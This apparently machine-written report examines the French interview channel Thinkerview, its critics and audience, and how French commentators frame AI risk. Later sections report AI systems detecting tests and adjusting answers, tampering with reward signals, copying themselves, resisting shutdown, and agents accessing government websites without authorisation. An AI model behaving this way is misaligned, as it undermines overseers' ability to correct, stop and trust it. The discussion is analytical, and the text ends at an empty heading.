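# Thinkerview and the French-language public debate on AI and its risks

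## What is Thinkerview and how does it interview?

Thinkerview is a French YouTube channel and podcast that publishes long, live and unedited interviews. The guest sits on a plain grey chair and answers questions from an off-camera host who goes by Sky. Guests have included physicists, bankers, former spies, activists and senior politicians, and the conversations cover geopolitics, finance, the media, climate and technology. The channel started out close to hacker culture. It became widely known in France during the Yellow Vest protests, which began in late 2018 over fuel taxes and grew into a demand for democratic reform. During a later presidential campaign, the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon talked with Sky for almost five hours.

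### Origins, aims and output

Some sources say the channel began at the end of 2012, while Zak Vescera's essay *Searching for Sky* gives 2013. Vescera, a labour reporter at the news outlet The Tyee, wrote the essay as a 2023 fellow of FASPE, a fellowship programme in professional ethics, and it brings together much of the criticism that French journalists have made of the channel. Dated episodes go back at least to July 2013. *Thinkerview Vidéos*, an episode list in the podcast directory PodM8, includes an interview on 2 July with Eric Filiol, a cryptanalyst who once worked for the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, and one two days later with Jérémie Zimmermann of the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net. Episode titles from the next two years deal with net neutrality, big data, a hacker's court case, the risk of a "cyber dictatorship", terrorism and a new French intelligence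 law. Titles are thin evidence of what guests argued, but these suggest that the channel first treated technology as a matter of surveillance, law and state power.

On its website, Thinkerview lists three aims: to test ideas and public statements by finding their flaws and limits, to listen to points of view that get little media coverage, and to understand the full complexity of the world's present and future problems. In its motto, it promises interviews "déformatées", roughly "freed from the usual format", in a world of partly redacted information. The site also quotes Marc Ullmann, without introducing him, describing the group as independent and a product of the internet. Ullmann contrasts it with most think tanks, which he says answer to political parties or private interests.

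These aims conflict, because a host has reason to let guests talk in order to hear neglected views but has to interrupt them to expose flaws. Much of the criticism of Thinkerview concerns how Sky handles this conflict.

By 30 November 2018 the channel had posted 126 interviews, which ran from 16 to 140 minutes, and it was publishing noticeably more often than in 2013. Apple Podcasts' *Thinkerview* page listed 348 episodes in November 2024, and the *Thinkerview* page on Rephonic, a commercial podcast database, listed 404 in May 2026. The channel therefore added about three episodes a month between those two dates, compared with fewer than two a month in its first six years. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure counts videos, while the later ones count items in a podcast feed that started several years after the channel.

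The guests have changed too. In 2013 they included cryptanalysts and net-neutrality campaigners. The four latest episodes that Rephonic listed, a small sample, included interviews with Juan Branco, as a candidate in the 2027 presidential election; Jean Messiha, a polemicist and politician; and Vincent Louault, a sitting senator.

### How an interview works

Thinkerview broadcasts each interview live, at a date and time listed on its site, and keeps the full recording online. Viewers can watch on YouTube, Facebook or PeerTube, a free-software alternative to YouTube, or download the audio as a podcast. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone reuse the material for non-commercial purposes if they share the result on the same terms and link to the complete original. The link requirement fits the channel's objection to editing, because someone who sees a clip can go back to the whole conversation.

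Interviews last about two hours on average, according to Vescera, who describes them as loose and often meandering. Sky has no formal background in journalism and rarely interrupts guests unless they allude to Sky's identity. The questions cover the guest's field, job, salary, activism and political or philosophical background. François Boulo, a spokesman for the Yellow Vests, said during an appearance that the channel had in some ways realised the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's dream of democratising education and information.

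Some listeners do not find Sky a patient host. One reviewer on Apple Podcasts wrote in 2019 that the guests were excellent and seldom appeared elsewhere, but that Sky interrupted them, added personal comments and let a fixed way of thinking show through the questions. A more recent reviewer on Rephonic also praises the guests but says the host should let them speak. Two complaints among some 9,600 ratings, which average 4.8 out of 5, prove little about the typical interview. They do suggest that Sky intervenes more than the channel's reputation implies, though interrupting guests does not necessarily mean testing their claims.

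Thinkerview refers constantly to a "community" that supports its programmes and proposes questions for the guests. The team consists of volunteers, and the site asks supporters to donate through Tipeee, a French platform for funding online creators. Thinkerview says donations are its only regular income. Vescera found in public records that it had also once received a €50,000 grant from France's national cultural service. A single grant is compatible with Thinkerview's claim about its regular income, but it means public money has helped pay for a channel that presents itself as independent.

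Scholars have studied this arrangement with critical discourse analysis, a method that examines people's words together with their social position and the setting in which they speak. For Thinkerview, this includes the announcement of the interview, the preparation and introduction of the guest, the hidden questioner and the absence of editing. Researchers call these elements the interview's "scenography", a term borrowed from theater. They argue that the format allows guests to correct their reputations. A guest arrives with a prior ethos, the image that the audience has already formed through newspapers, television or the guest's opponents. Two hours of uninterrupted talk let the guest build a new image, called a discursive ethos, through the conversation itself.

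The argument is persuasive about what the format makes possible, and it helps to explain why people who distrust journalists might accept the invitation. It applies equally to guests whom the press has treated unfairly and to guests who deserve their bad reputation. Discourse analysis cannot establish how many viewers change their minds, because it studies the staging and the talk without surveying the audience. *La redécouverte d'un ethos journalistique avec la chaîne YouTube Thinkerview*, a 2019 article in the French journal *Études digitales*, used the same tools to look at the public's side of the exchange. It describes a loyal following that gradually brings its own themes and habits into the critical handling of information. On that reading, the channel and its viewers influence each other, and the channel's agenda depends partly on what regular viewers already care about.

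### Anonymity, weak challenge and Russian guests

The French press became interested in Thinkerview after Yellow Vest supporters found it. In March 2019 *Le Monde*'s magazine profiled it as a channel that wanted to hack the media and, as Vescera relates, judged Sky's ideology "unclassifiable". The public news site franceinfo asked who was behind a channel that was "surfing" on the protests, and its journalist Clément Parot argued that the format lends credibility to views that do not deserve it. The weekly *Marianne* was warmer, with a headline about the triumph of unformatted news. Sky told the magazine *Les Inrockuptibles* that news in France had become "counterproductive". Vescera draws on all four articles, and the ethical case in *Searching for Sky* develops doubts French reporters had already raised.

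Anonymity is central to that case. Sky grants few interviews, and only on condition that reporters take no photographs, ask nothing about the past and publish nothing that might identify him. Vescera compares him with Joe Rogan, the American podcaster, who also draws criticism for letting outlandish claims pass. Because Rogan's identity is public, his listeners can dispute his views face to face, find out who funds him and search public records for affiliations that might affect his work. Sky's listeners can do much less of this, although Thinkerview does list an editorial board.

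Fabrice Epelboin, who teaches at Sciences Po in Paris, defended Sky's secrecy in *Marianne*. Epelboin had known Sky for years without ever asking for a surname, and called the secrecy "a typical hacker's habit", meant to keep other people out of danger. Writers during the French Revolution also used pseudonyms to escape reprisals, although, as Vescera points out, many of those anonymous papers printed fabrications too. Vescera doubts that reporters in present-day France need such protection, but concedes that the country is no model of press freedom. Reporters Without Borders counted more than 80 journalists as victims of police violence during the Yellow Vest protests.

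Epelboin's explanation of where the habit comes from is plausible, but it does not answer the objection, which is about what the audience can check. A host could keep their name private and still publish detailed accounts and a declaration of interests, which would answer much of Vescera's complaint.

There is firmer evidence for the complaint that Thinkerview does not challenge its guests enough, because the interviews are public. In 2016 the Belgian essayist Michel Collon claimed on the channel that the CIA was training European followers of the Islamic State in camps that Saudi Arabia financed. Collon gave no proof, and Sky did not ask for any. One exchange cannot show how often this happens, but it is hard to reconcile with the channel's stated aim of finding the flaws in what people say. Because the interviews are broadcast live and unedited, there is also no later stage for adding a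 correction.

Thinkerview leaves fact-checking to its viewers. Its interview pages tell them to source and verify the facts, and link to CaptainFact, a collaborative fact-checking tool. The French developer Benjamin Piouffle created the tool in 2016, and a non-profit association of about 30 members has run it since 2019, as board member Basile Asti explains in The Trusted Web's *Misinformation Fighting Directory*. A user adds a video to the CaptainFact site, contributors extract statements from it, and others supply sources that confirm a statement, refute it or put it in context. People who have installed CaptainFact's browser extension then see the verdicts on the YouTube video itself, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *CaptainFact*. Asti argues that citizens have to share the work because no central fact-checking desk can keep up with the volume of misinformation online.

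Vescera dates Thinkerview's use of CaptainFact to 2018, two years after Collon's appearance. A CaptainFact link also appears on the page of an earlier broadcast about AI, Thinkerview's *Laurent Alexandre* (2017), but the channel may have added it later. Viewers on YouTube or Facebook see the checks only if they look for them. According to Asti, the tool works only on YouTube and Facebook video, so it doesn't help podcast listeners. On the page for Thinkerview's *De l’éducation à la guerre ou de la guerre, à l’éducation ?*, the link lacks a video number and so doesn't lead to a specific interview. Crowd-checking can help a viewer who is already suspicious, but for everyone else it is a poor substitute for a follow-up question from the host.

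Sky's failure to press his guests matters more when they represent a government. He has interviewed Artem Studennikov of the Russian embassy in Paris, as well as a spokesman for the Russian state outlet Sputnik and the head of the French branch of the state broadcaster Russia Today. He interviewed the two media figures before Russia invaded Ukraine. Sky calls himself "apolitical" and says he deliberately spoils his ballot at elections. That may well be true, but it concerns French party politics and has little to do with how an interviewer should question a foreign state's envoy. The guest list alone does not demonstrate a pro-Russian agenda, since a channel looking for viewpoints with little media coverage could invite the same people in good faith. But a format that lets guests repair their reputations at length, with a host who seldom asks for evidence, is convenient for anyone whose job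 is to improve a government's image.

### Three concerns about AI

Thinkerview's site sorts its interviews under nine subjects. Artificial intelligence is not one of them, and the closest is "Internet / Technologies". Guests who talk about AI may therefore come from finance, defence, medicine or politics, and they may not all worry about the same risks.

Concentration of power is the worry that AI gives a few companies or states too much control over other people. This can happen even if the technology works as intended. A system that does exactly what its owner wants could make it worse, because the owner would need fewer employees, officials or soldiers to cooperate.

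Digital sovereignty means a country's or region's ability to run and govern its own computing, data and AI without depending on foreign suppliers. A French ministry that rents its computing from an American company lacks some of this ability, even if the service works well, because a foreign firm or government could change the terms or cut off access. Building a national champion would ease that dependence, but it might also concentrate a great deal of power over French citizens in one French company.

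Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. The usual explanation of how this could happen starts with a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Because developers train a system rather than write its aims line by line, it may acquire unintended aims while appearing to behave well. If it is also capable enough to resist correction, the mistake may become impossible to undo. A system that France owned and operated could fail in the same way as one from a foreign supplier.

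## How large are its audience and influence beside other French media and creators?

Thinkerview grew from 200,000 to 310,000 subscribers in the year the Yellow Vests took it up, according to *Le Monde* figures that Vescera cites. By the second half of 2023, roughly four and a half years later, it had more than 1.1 million. It grew faster in percentage terms during the protests (55%, against about a third a year afterwards), but gained more subscribers per year after them (about 175,000, against 110,000). This continued growth suggests that its appeal wasn't limited to Yellow Vest supporters, since it would otherwise probably have stalled once the movement faded. The 2023 total is three years old and may understate the present one.

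### Why the figures are hard to compare

Thinkerview has nearly twice as many YouTube subscribers as *Le Monde* has digital subscriptions, but these figures can't be used to compare the size of their audiences. *Le Monde* has more than 600,000 digital subscriptions and *Le Figaro* 315,000, according to *France* (2026), a country profile by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Newspaper subscribers pay, while subscribing to a YouTube channel is free. Some YouTube subscribers never come back, and many regular viewers never subscribe.

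Vescera credits Thinkerview with millions of views on YouTube and millions more from livestreams on Facebook and elsewhere, but does not say over what period. Views measure plays rather than people, so someone who watches ten interviews adds at least ten views. Thinkerview also lists its own Android and iPhone apps on its site. No single platform's count covers the whole audience, and adding the counts together would include some people twice.

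In May 2026 Rephonic listed the podcast as 77th in France on Spotify and 103rd on Apple Podcasts, where it was 21st in the society and culture category. It also appeared in that category's charts in Switzerland (73rd) and Belgium (126th), so part of its audience lives outside France. Ranks don't measure the gaps between shows, so the show in 77th place might have half as many listeners as the leader, or a hundredth. Podcast charts also leave out people who watch on YouTube, where Thinkerview built its following.

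Weekly reach comes closest to a count of people. The Reuters Institute measures it in the *Digital News Report*, a yearly online survey that covered 48 markets in 2026. Respondents see a short list of news brands, which the institute draws up with local experts, and tick the ones they used for news in the past week. The results therefore depend on respondents' memory and on which brands are listed. A source missing from the list gets no score, which doesn't mean that nobody used it. Viewers may also not think of a two-hour Thinkerview interview with a physicist as news.

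Subscriber numbers do not show how many people Thinkerview reaches each week. If each of its 1.1 million subscribers were a different person living in France, they would make up about 1.6% of the population. Its weekly reach could be lower, since many subscribers do not watch every week, or higher, since people also watch without subscribing.

### Which creators do French people name?

For the Reuters Institute's *Mapping News Creators and Influencers in Social and Video Networks*, published in 2025, researchers let people in 24 countries write in names, because a fixed list of brands would leave out any channel its compilers had overlooked. The questions went to respondents who had used Facebook, X, YouTube, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok for news in the past week. Each answered about one network, which the survey software picked at random from those they used. Respondents said whether they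 paid most attention there to traditional media, digital-first outlets, creators who mostly cover news or creators who occasionally do. They could then name up to three examples of each.

The researchers pooled these answers with replies to a similar question from 2024. They used text-clustering software to merge misspellings and alternative names, repeated the work with ChatGPT and checked both sets of results by hand. This left about 40,000 individuals across the 24 countries. The Reuters Institute warns that the counts cannot reliably show what proportion of people follow any one individual.

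In France, 16% of people regularly paid attention to creators on these networks, and 24% to news brands or journalists. The share for creators was lower in Germany (10%) and Britain (12%), and nearly twice as high in Brazil (30%). The Reuters Institute suggests that the French figure is modest partly because established publishers there have been fairly good at using social networks to distribute their own commentators' work. Pascal Praud, a right-leaning broadcaster, came fourth among the individuals French respondents named.

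Hugo Travers, who publishes short explanatory news videos as HugoDécrypte, was the most-mentioned individual by a wide margin, and received more mentions than any mainstream media account in France. Others in the top 15 included the environmental journalist Hugo Clément, Elon Musk and Marine Le Pen. Neither Thinkerview nor Sky was in the top 15. Thinkerview was also not among the eight most-mentioned brands, a list on which the video publisher Brut ranked ahead of *Le Monde* and the investigative site Mediapart.

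This is fairly good evidence that Thinkerview is not one of the first names French people think of when asked about news on social media, but weaker evidence about the size of its audience. The Reuters Institute's *France*, a companion page to the study, explains that differences near the bottom of the list are very small, so a creator could miss the top 15 by a handful of mentions. The researchers also counted individuals and brands separately unless a brand was clearly one person's work, which could have split the channel's total if some respondents wrote "Sky" and others "Thinkerview". The question did not cover podcast apps.

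A comparison of YouTube channels shows that subscriber counts are a poor guide to who gets named. The 2023 figure for Thinkerview comes from Vescera, and the others come from the Reuters Institute and its 2026 profile of France.

| YouTube channel | Subscribers | Year of count | Place among the 15 most-named individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezie (gaming and youth culture) | 19.5 million | 2025 | 8th |
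| HugoDécrypte (news) | 3.5 million | 2025 | 1st |
| Gaspard G (news and politics) | over 1.5 million | 2026 | not listed |
| Thinkerview (long interviews) | over 1.1 million | 2023 | not listed |
| Clément Viktorovitch (political rhetoric) | 0.4 million | 2025 | 11th |

Viktorovitch made the list with well under half as many subscribers as Thinkerview. Gaspard G has more subscribers than either but was not on it. Viktorovitch also hosts a morning show on the streaming platform Twitch, so his YouTube subscribers are only part of his following. HugoDécrypte has most of his followers outside YouTube, with 7 million on TikTok and 5 million on Instagram.

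### What changed in 2026

In 2026, the Reuters Institute found that 29% of French respondents said they got some news from creators, but only 3% said creators met all their news needs. The earlier 16% figure came from a different question, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the audience grew.

The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) reports that HugoDécrypte now reaches 28% of people under 35. That is twice the figure for the television channel TF1 or for *Le Figaro*, which implies about 14% each. In the online ranking for all ages he comes seventh, just behind the public news service France Info. Thinkerview has no comparable score, but these figures give an idea of the reach it would need to be a leading news source for young people in France.

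The Reuters Institute's account of France also highlights Brut, Konbini, Hugo Clément, Squeezie and Legend, but does not mention Thinkerview. Legend, hosted by the YouTuber Guillaume Pley, is a long interview show too, and the institute calls it a "breakout hit", so the length of Thinkerview's programmes probably doesn't explain its absence.

Thinkerview and Legend share some of their audience. Rephonic lists Legend among the podcasts that Thinkerview's subscribers also follow, along with Sismique, a show about where the world is heading, and *C ce soir*, from the public broadcaster France Télévisions. At least some Thinkerview listeners evidently still follow mainstream media, even though distrust of the press helped make the channel popular.

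French outlets differ in size and in their commercial ties to AI companies. According to the Reuters Institute, *Le Monde* gave OpenAI access to its content in 2024 in return for a large undisclosed payment, signed a deal with the AI search company Perplexity in 2025 and now works with Meta AI. People who already doubt the paper's independence could easily cite these deals, though the deals don't show that its reporting has been affected. Specialist channels such as Lê Nguyên Hoang's Science4All may matter more to viewers who follow AI closely than their size suggests. HugoDécrypte has brought the subject to a much broader public.

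### HugoDécrypte's interview with Yoshua Bengio

In January 2026 HugoDécrypte interviewed Yoshua Bengio for an hour and 11 minutes. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Stellar Moments' *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) dates the interview to 25 January and summarizes it in detail, with quotations in French.

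Bengio begins with loss of control. He says that building machines more capable than people would be like creating a new species stronger than us. The interviewer asks why we could not just unplug them. Bengio answers that shutting down AI would badly harm an economy that relied on it in hospitals, transport and defence. He adds that millions of copies would be running in thousands of organisations, and that a country that switched off its own could not make others do the same. Finally, he says, a superintelligent system whose aims conflicted with ours would foresee an attempt to shut it down and prepare for it.

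The last of these answers depends on Bengio's claim that an AI system would try to protect itself without being programmed to, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. He points out that current systems can tell when people are testing them and adjust their answers, that they sometimes tamper with the reward signal used in their training, and that in experiments they have copied themselves to other machines. These results make the worry more concrete, but copying files in an experiment falls far short of defeating a determined effort to shut a system down. Bengio's economic and practical objections to unplugging AI hold even if it never develops aims of its own.

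Bengio considers deliberate misuse a nearer danger. Companies make DNA to order and screen requests against lists of known pathogens, but AI can help design new ones that are not on the lists. A person would still have to release the pathogen, although he thinks capable robots could eventually do this. He also worries about persuasion. Leading models change people's minds at least as well as human persuaders, and they tend to flatter their users, partly because the people who rate answers during training prefer pleasant ones. He has to tell AI tools explicitly to criticise his research ideas.

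The interview comes closest to ordinary politics when Bengio discusses concentration of power. He says that whoever controls superintelligence will have more economic and political power than a number of states, and adds, "for me, that's the end of democracy". He does not see the heads of AI companies as villains. Several have told him privately that they are afraid, but a company that slows down to work on safety loses ground to competitors that don't.

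Bengio then applies the argument to Europe. If only the United States and China had the most advanced AI, European companies would have to rent it from suppliers who could cut them off. He imagines an American firm whose AI lets it halve its workforce while its European rival, using a weaker system, can cut only 10%. The rival goes bankrupt, and its profits and tax revenue move abroad. The US government could also threaten to withdraw access if Europe taxed American technology companies. Bengio therefore wants Europe to develop advanced AI as an insurance policy and a deterrent, and cites the French company Mistral as proof that a small team can come close to the leaders.

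This advice is hard to reconcile with Bengio's account of the companies, because if competition makes developers careless, another serious competitor could make things worse. His answer seems to be that allied democracies should share the cost and build systems around privacy and ethical limits. That might help if the joint project kept to those limits even when it fell behind and the pressure to drop them was greatest.

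Bengio's other remedies include treaties modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and AI systems that predict whether another system is about to cross a moral red line, though he concedes that such monitoring is not yet good enough. He also proposes compulsory insurance for AI companies. Insurers would charge more for riskier systems, which would give developers a financial reason to make them safer. However, insurers usually base premiums on past losses, and there are none for an unprecedented catastrophe. Stellar Moments also treats the pricing of catastrophic risk as an open question. Bengio nonetheless calls himself an optimist, and points to how quickly Europe raised military spending after Russia invaded Ukraine.

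France's most popular news creator among the young has given more than an hour to an argument that links loss of control over AI to democracy and European dependence. His 28% reach covers everything he publishes, mostly much shorter videos, so it doesn't show that a similar share watched Bengio to the end.

### Evidence of influence

A channel with a modest audience can still have influence if politicians take it seriously, as Jean-Luc Mélenchon clearly did. He gave it an interview of nearly five hours, which covered the presidential campaign, his climate policy and a cottage garden. Vescera recounts that after one in the morning Mélenchon lost track of the conversation, while Sky still had more questions. A candidate has few free evenings, so Mélenchon must have thought these viewers worth reaching, though that doesn't show whether the interview won him any votes.

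According to Vescera, Thinkerview began to attract more prestigious guests after its audience grew during the Yellow Vest protests. The larger audience probably drew these guests, who then brought viewers of their own. Politicians were still giving it interviews in 2026.

HugoDécrypte has more access to officeholders than Thinkerview. The Reuters Institute reports that he interviewed Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky in 2024, attends press conferences at the Élysée Palace and has asked Donald Trump a question. Broadcasters have also turned to YouTubers. TF1 has commissioned a series from Gaspard G for the 2027 election that combines long political interviews with archive footage. Thinkerview was doing long political interviews years earlier, but TF1 could equally have taken the format from Legend or from foreign podcasts.

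The Institut du Numérique Responsable, which promotes responsible computing, includes Thinkerview in its online toolbox as training material for beginners, a small sign that professionals find the channel useful. It files Thinkerview under climate, economy and industry, with no keyword for AI, and recommends it for discussions of energy and resource limits.

These examples show that Thinkerview has some standing in French public life, but not that it has influenced opinion or policy on AI. A minister or parliamentary committee that relied on one of its AI interviews would be direct evidence of an effect on policy. To measure an effect on the public, researchers would need to track viewers' opinions over time and compare them with those of similar people who had not watched. The Reuters Institute instead studies which sources people use and how they rate them. It finds that French 18- to 24-year-olds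 consider news creators more trustworthy than mainstream media, which may make them easier to persuade. But that result covers creators in general, and any claim that Thinkerview in particular has changed what French people think about AI would be a guess.

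## What have its guests told viewers about AI?

Thinkerview interviewed Laurent Alexandre about artificial intelligence on 8 November 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT. Alexandre is a surgeon and entrepreneur who founded the French health website Doctissimo and became a prominent, deliberately provocative commentator on AI. This is the only confirmed interview, and the record is far from complete, so it can't represent everything the channel's guests have said about AI.

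### How complete is the record?

*Thinkerview (2013)*, an unofficial database entry, lists 359 interviews between 30 January 2013 and 17 March 2025. Its running total of 128 at the end of 2018 is close to the 126 the channel had posted by that November. Thinkerview broadcast 26 interviews in 2017, 56 in 2018 and 53 in 2019, and then between 31 and 35 a year. Alexandre therefore appeared just before the channel's busiest period.

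Dated lists of titles cover only about one interview in twelve, and none of those titles mentions AI. PodM8 has 20 titles from July 2013 to June 2015, and TheTVDB's *Season 12* has ten from 11 January to 14 March 2024.

The 2024 gap is more surprising, since ChatGPT had been out for over a year and the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act on 13 March. Sky's guests in those nine weeks included a supermarket executive on inflation, two farmers, a comedian and the reggae singer Tiken Jah Fakoly. The title closest to AI was about "fichage politique", or keeping files on people's political views, and the guest was the far-right politician Marion Maréchal.

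Ten titles are too few to show that the channel was neglecting AI. If one interview in ten were about AI, a run of ten would include none about a third of the time. The interviews that TheTVDB lists averaged two hours and 18 minutes, long enough for AI to come up in a conversation about jobs or finance. Neither list covers any of the years from 2016 to 2023, so the philosopher Éric Sadin, the political scientist Asma Mhalla and other well-known French commentators on AI may have been guests without being listed.

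Rephonic's users can search transcripts of the podcast. A search for "intelligence artificielle" would find passages in interviews on other subjects as well as whole interviews about AI, so it would be a much better guide than the titles to how often Sky raises AI.

An interview's title alone doesn't show that the guest discussed AI. On 14 April 2014, Thinkerview interviewed the entrepreneur Gilles Babinet about big data, the collection and analysis of very large data sets. Developers use such data to train AI systems, but a conversation about it in 2014 could easily have covered only advertising or privacy. Without evidence that Babinet discussed AI, the interview doesn't belong in the record. The same applies to the conversation two months earlier about a possible "cyber dictatorship", even though its title suggests a worry about concentration of power.

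### What Alexandre was arguing in 2017

Thinkerview's page for the Alexandre interview gives the broadcast time, 10:30 a.m., and links to the recording, but has no transcript, summary or list of questions. Alexandre's writing from the period shows what he believed at the time, but not what he said to Sky.

His book *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences") came out in autumn 2017, shortly before the interview. It begins with the point that companies can copy a trained AI system almost for free, while a society needs decades to educate each person. Alexandre argues that as machines take over more mental work, people will keep well-paid jobs only if they can do something AI can't or can use AI better than others. He expects this to favour people with high measured intelligence. Differences in ability that societies have mostly tolerated would then lead to much larger differences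 in income.

Alexandre attributes a large part of those differences to genes and thinks politicians avoid the subject. He wants schools to use neuroscience and AI to adapt teaching to each child. He expects parents and governments to eventually consider more radical ways to raise intelligence, including embryo selection and brain implants.

The claim about genes doesn't set a limit on what different schooling could achieve, because heritability measures only how much of the variation between people in a particular population is associated with genetic differences, under the conditions in which they live. The economic part of the argument is also questionable, because AI might help weaker workers most by giving them skills that only experts used to have. Pay gaps within an occupation could then shrink even as the total number of jobs fell.

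In the other main part of his argument, Alexandre warned that Europe would become a technological colony. It had no companies comparable in size to the largest American internet companies or Chinese ones such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which had the data, money and engineers to develop AI. The French government had not settled its own policy when he spoke, and the mathematician Cédric Villani, then a member of parliament, was still preparing the report on AI that he delivered in March 2018.

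The Progressive Post, a magazine published by a foundation close to Europe's social democrats, later covered the same two themes, interviewing Alexandre about AI's effect on human potential and inequality and presenting his views on the European Union's slow response. It also lists a later book of his, whose title is a question about whether AI will kill democracy too.

This range makes Alexandre hard to classify, since his main concern could be inequality, digital sovereignty or concentration of power. The best guide is the remedy he puts first, which in *La Guerre des intelligences* is schools and the development of human intelligence. That puts him under work and inequality. A commentator worried mostly about sovereignty would start with European companies and data centres, and one worried mostly about concentration of power would start with limits on the dominant companies. The classification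 fits his thinking in 2017 better than it fits the broadcast, since Sky may have spent most of the time on American technology companies.

Sky's own views on AI are harder still to establish. Vescera's FASPE essay describes a host whose loose questioning leaves guests free to talk, so Alexandre may have made his argument without much resistance, but this is a guess based on Sky's general habits. Only the recording can show whether Sky asked for evidence on genes and intelligence or questioned Alexandre's interests as the founder of several technology companies.

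### Alexandre and Luc Julia in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Alexandre appeared before the National Assembly's fact-finding mission on AI. He testified alongside the essayist Olivier Babeau, with whom he co-founded the think tank Institut Sapiens, so he was not paired with an opponent. In a clip that circulated on X, Alexandre told the deputies that France was massively underestimating AI and had to "stop the denial".

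In 2017 he had mostly made predictions, but now he said AI already outperformed experts at several kinds of mental work, most visibly programming, and that models such as Anthropic's Claude did better than many people on particular tasks. He argued that continuing to play this down was a strategic mistake for people choosing a career and for institutions making policy.

He was right about programming. How fast this will change employment is less certain, because organisations still have to decide which work to hand over, who will check it and who is responsible when it goes wrong. A young person choosing a degree needs to know about these decisions as well as what the models can do.

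Alexandre singled out Luc Julia's reassurances as out of date. Julia, an engineer who worked on the technology behind Apple's voice assistant Siri, describes AI in his 2019 book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist") as a collection of specialised tools that people decide how to use. He thinks talk of machines rivalling human intelligence misleads the public about what these machines are.

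Villani takes a similar view of ChatGPT in an opinion piece for the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. He writes that an intelligent being thinks, reflects and draws on experience and sensation to work through a problem, and that ChatGPT does none of this. He calls it a sophisticated mathematical formula that uses statistics to produce answers from a body of text. But he also calls AI a technological revolution and says it is hard to predict how far it will disrupt daily life and civilisation.

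Villani and Alexandre could both be right, because Villani's definition concerns how a system arrives at its answers and Alexandre's argument concerns how good those answers are. A programmer can lose work to a model that has no sensations. Julia's position is harder to defend, because the idea of a specialised tool implies limits on what the system can do, and models that handle many kinds of expert work have gone well beyond the limits he described in 2019. Better programming scores don't refute his separate point that people decide how to use AI. That point depends on whether people can still understand and correct what AI systems do as those systems take on longer tasks.

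The progress that Alexandre described to the deputies also weakens his earlier case. In 2017 he wanted to raise human intelligence so that more people could stay useful alongside machines. If AI outperforms the experts too, high intelligence protects a worker much less, and income depends more on who owns the systems. His main concern would then shift from inequality between workers towards concentration of power, which better schools would do little to address.

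## How does its framing differ from anglophone AI-safety discourse?

Only one confirmed interview documents what Thinkerview has told its viewers about AI, which is too little to compare with a large body of English-language research and advocacy. It makes more sense to compare that work with the wider French debate, then ask how much of the French side Thinkerview demonstrably shares.

### The argument from loss of control

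The safety argument is that people could permanently lose control of AI systems, because these systems may surpass people at most mental work and developers cannot yet reliably set the systems' aims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, take an extreme position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Many safety researchers accept their premises but think this outcome is much less certain.

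The claim that developers lack reliable control now has support from within the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has joined other executives in calling for a slowdown because companies lack adequate safeguards for the most capable systems, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet set a system's aims precisely, but weaker evidence that a system could defeat an attempt to stop it, since OpenAI noticed the problem and halted the training.

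### The argument from power and dependence

Many French politicians, academics and executives begin with who owns the technology. American companies dominate generative AI, from models to cloud computing and distribution channels, according to *European Startups and Generative AI*, a study by the French international-relations institute Ifri. European institutions therefore rely on systems they do not control. In *IA et souveraineté européenne*, a written question to the government, the deputy Karamanli (2026) cites several European cybersecurity projects that now use foreign AI models whose training data and parameters no European authority has audited.

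Finally, owners can turn this reliance into power, as the French-Tunisian political scientist Asma Mhalla has argued at length. In *Du bon usage de la technologie*, an interview with Politique Internationale, she calls the largest technology companies "systemic players". They work in so many sectors, and supply so much of what governments need, that they now act in diplomacy and war as well as in markets. Mhalla cites Elon Musk, whose statements people treat like a head of state's, and Altman's 2023 world tour to promote ChatGPT. Her book *Cyberpunk*, which has sold more than 50,000 copies in France, describes Big Tech as a "parallel sovereignty" that controls people mostly through infrastructure, with less need for censorship or repression, according to Penguin Random House.

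Mhalla does not want to hand the same power to governments. She uses the term "Big States" for countries that work closely with these companies and use their tools to project power, and she finds the American and Chinese versions very similar. In democracies, she fears cheap mass surveillance. In Souveraine Tech's *L’État n'est plus stratège depuis longtemps*, she defines sovereignty as a people's capacity to govern itself under agreed political rules. By that definition, France would not become more sovereign if its government spied on citizens with a French-built system.

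Her remedies are better coordinated regulation and education in what she calls cognitive hygiene, such as taking a few seconds to question where content comes from. These look small compared with the power she describes, and thinking before sharing a video, for example, does nothing about a ministry's cloud contract.

Others put domestic capacity first. The European Commission proposed a "technological sovereignty package" on 3 June 2026, a year after announcing a plan to make Europe an "AI continent". La Grande Conversation's *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026) argues that Europe is nevertheless too small and too slow in its competition with the United States and China.

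Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, argued for domestic capacity under oath at a parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records him saying that he and his co-founders created Mistral to counter an emerging oligopoly. He warned that a foreign supplier could cut off access to AI that essential services and armies rely on, and that imported models would carry other countries' choices about language, culture and ethics. Mensch conceded that Europe cannot compete without any foreign suppliers, so for him sovereignty means the bargaining power a region gains by making and exporting some of its own digital services.

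Mensch's economic forecast is less convincing. He expects Europe to spend the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on AI within three or four years, or about €1 trillion, and says that importing it all would add that much to the trade deficit. Later in the hearing he put the revenue from the same computing capacity at about 8 trillion a year. The two figures differ by a factor of eight, so the size of the loss is unclear, though his point about bargaining power does not depend on it.

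### The example of GPT-6.1 Astra

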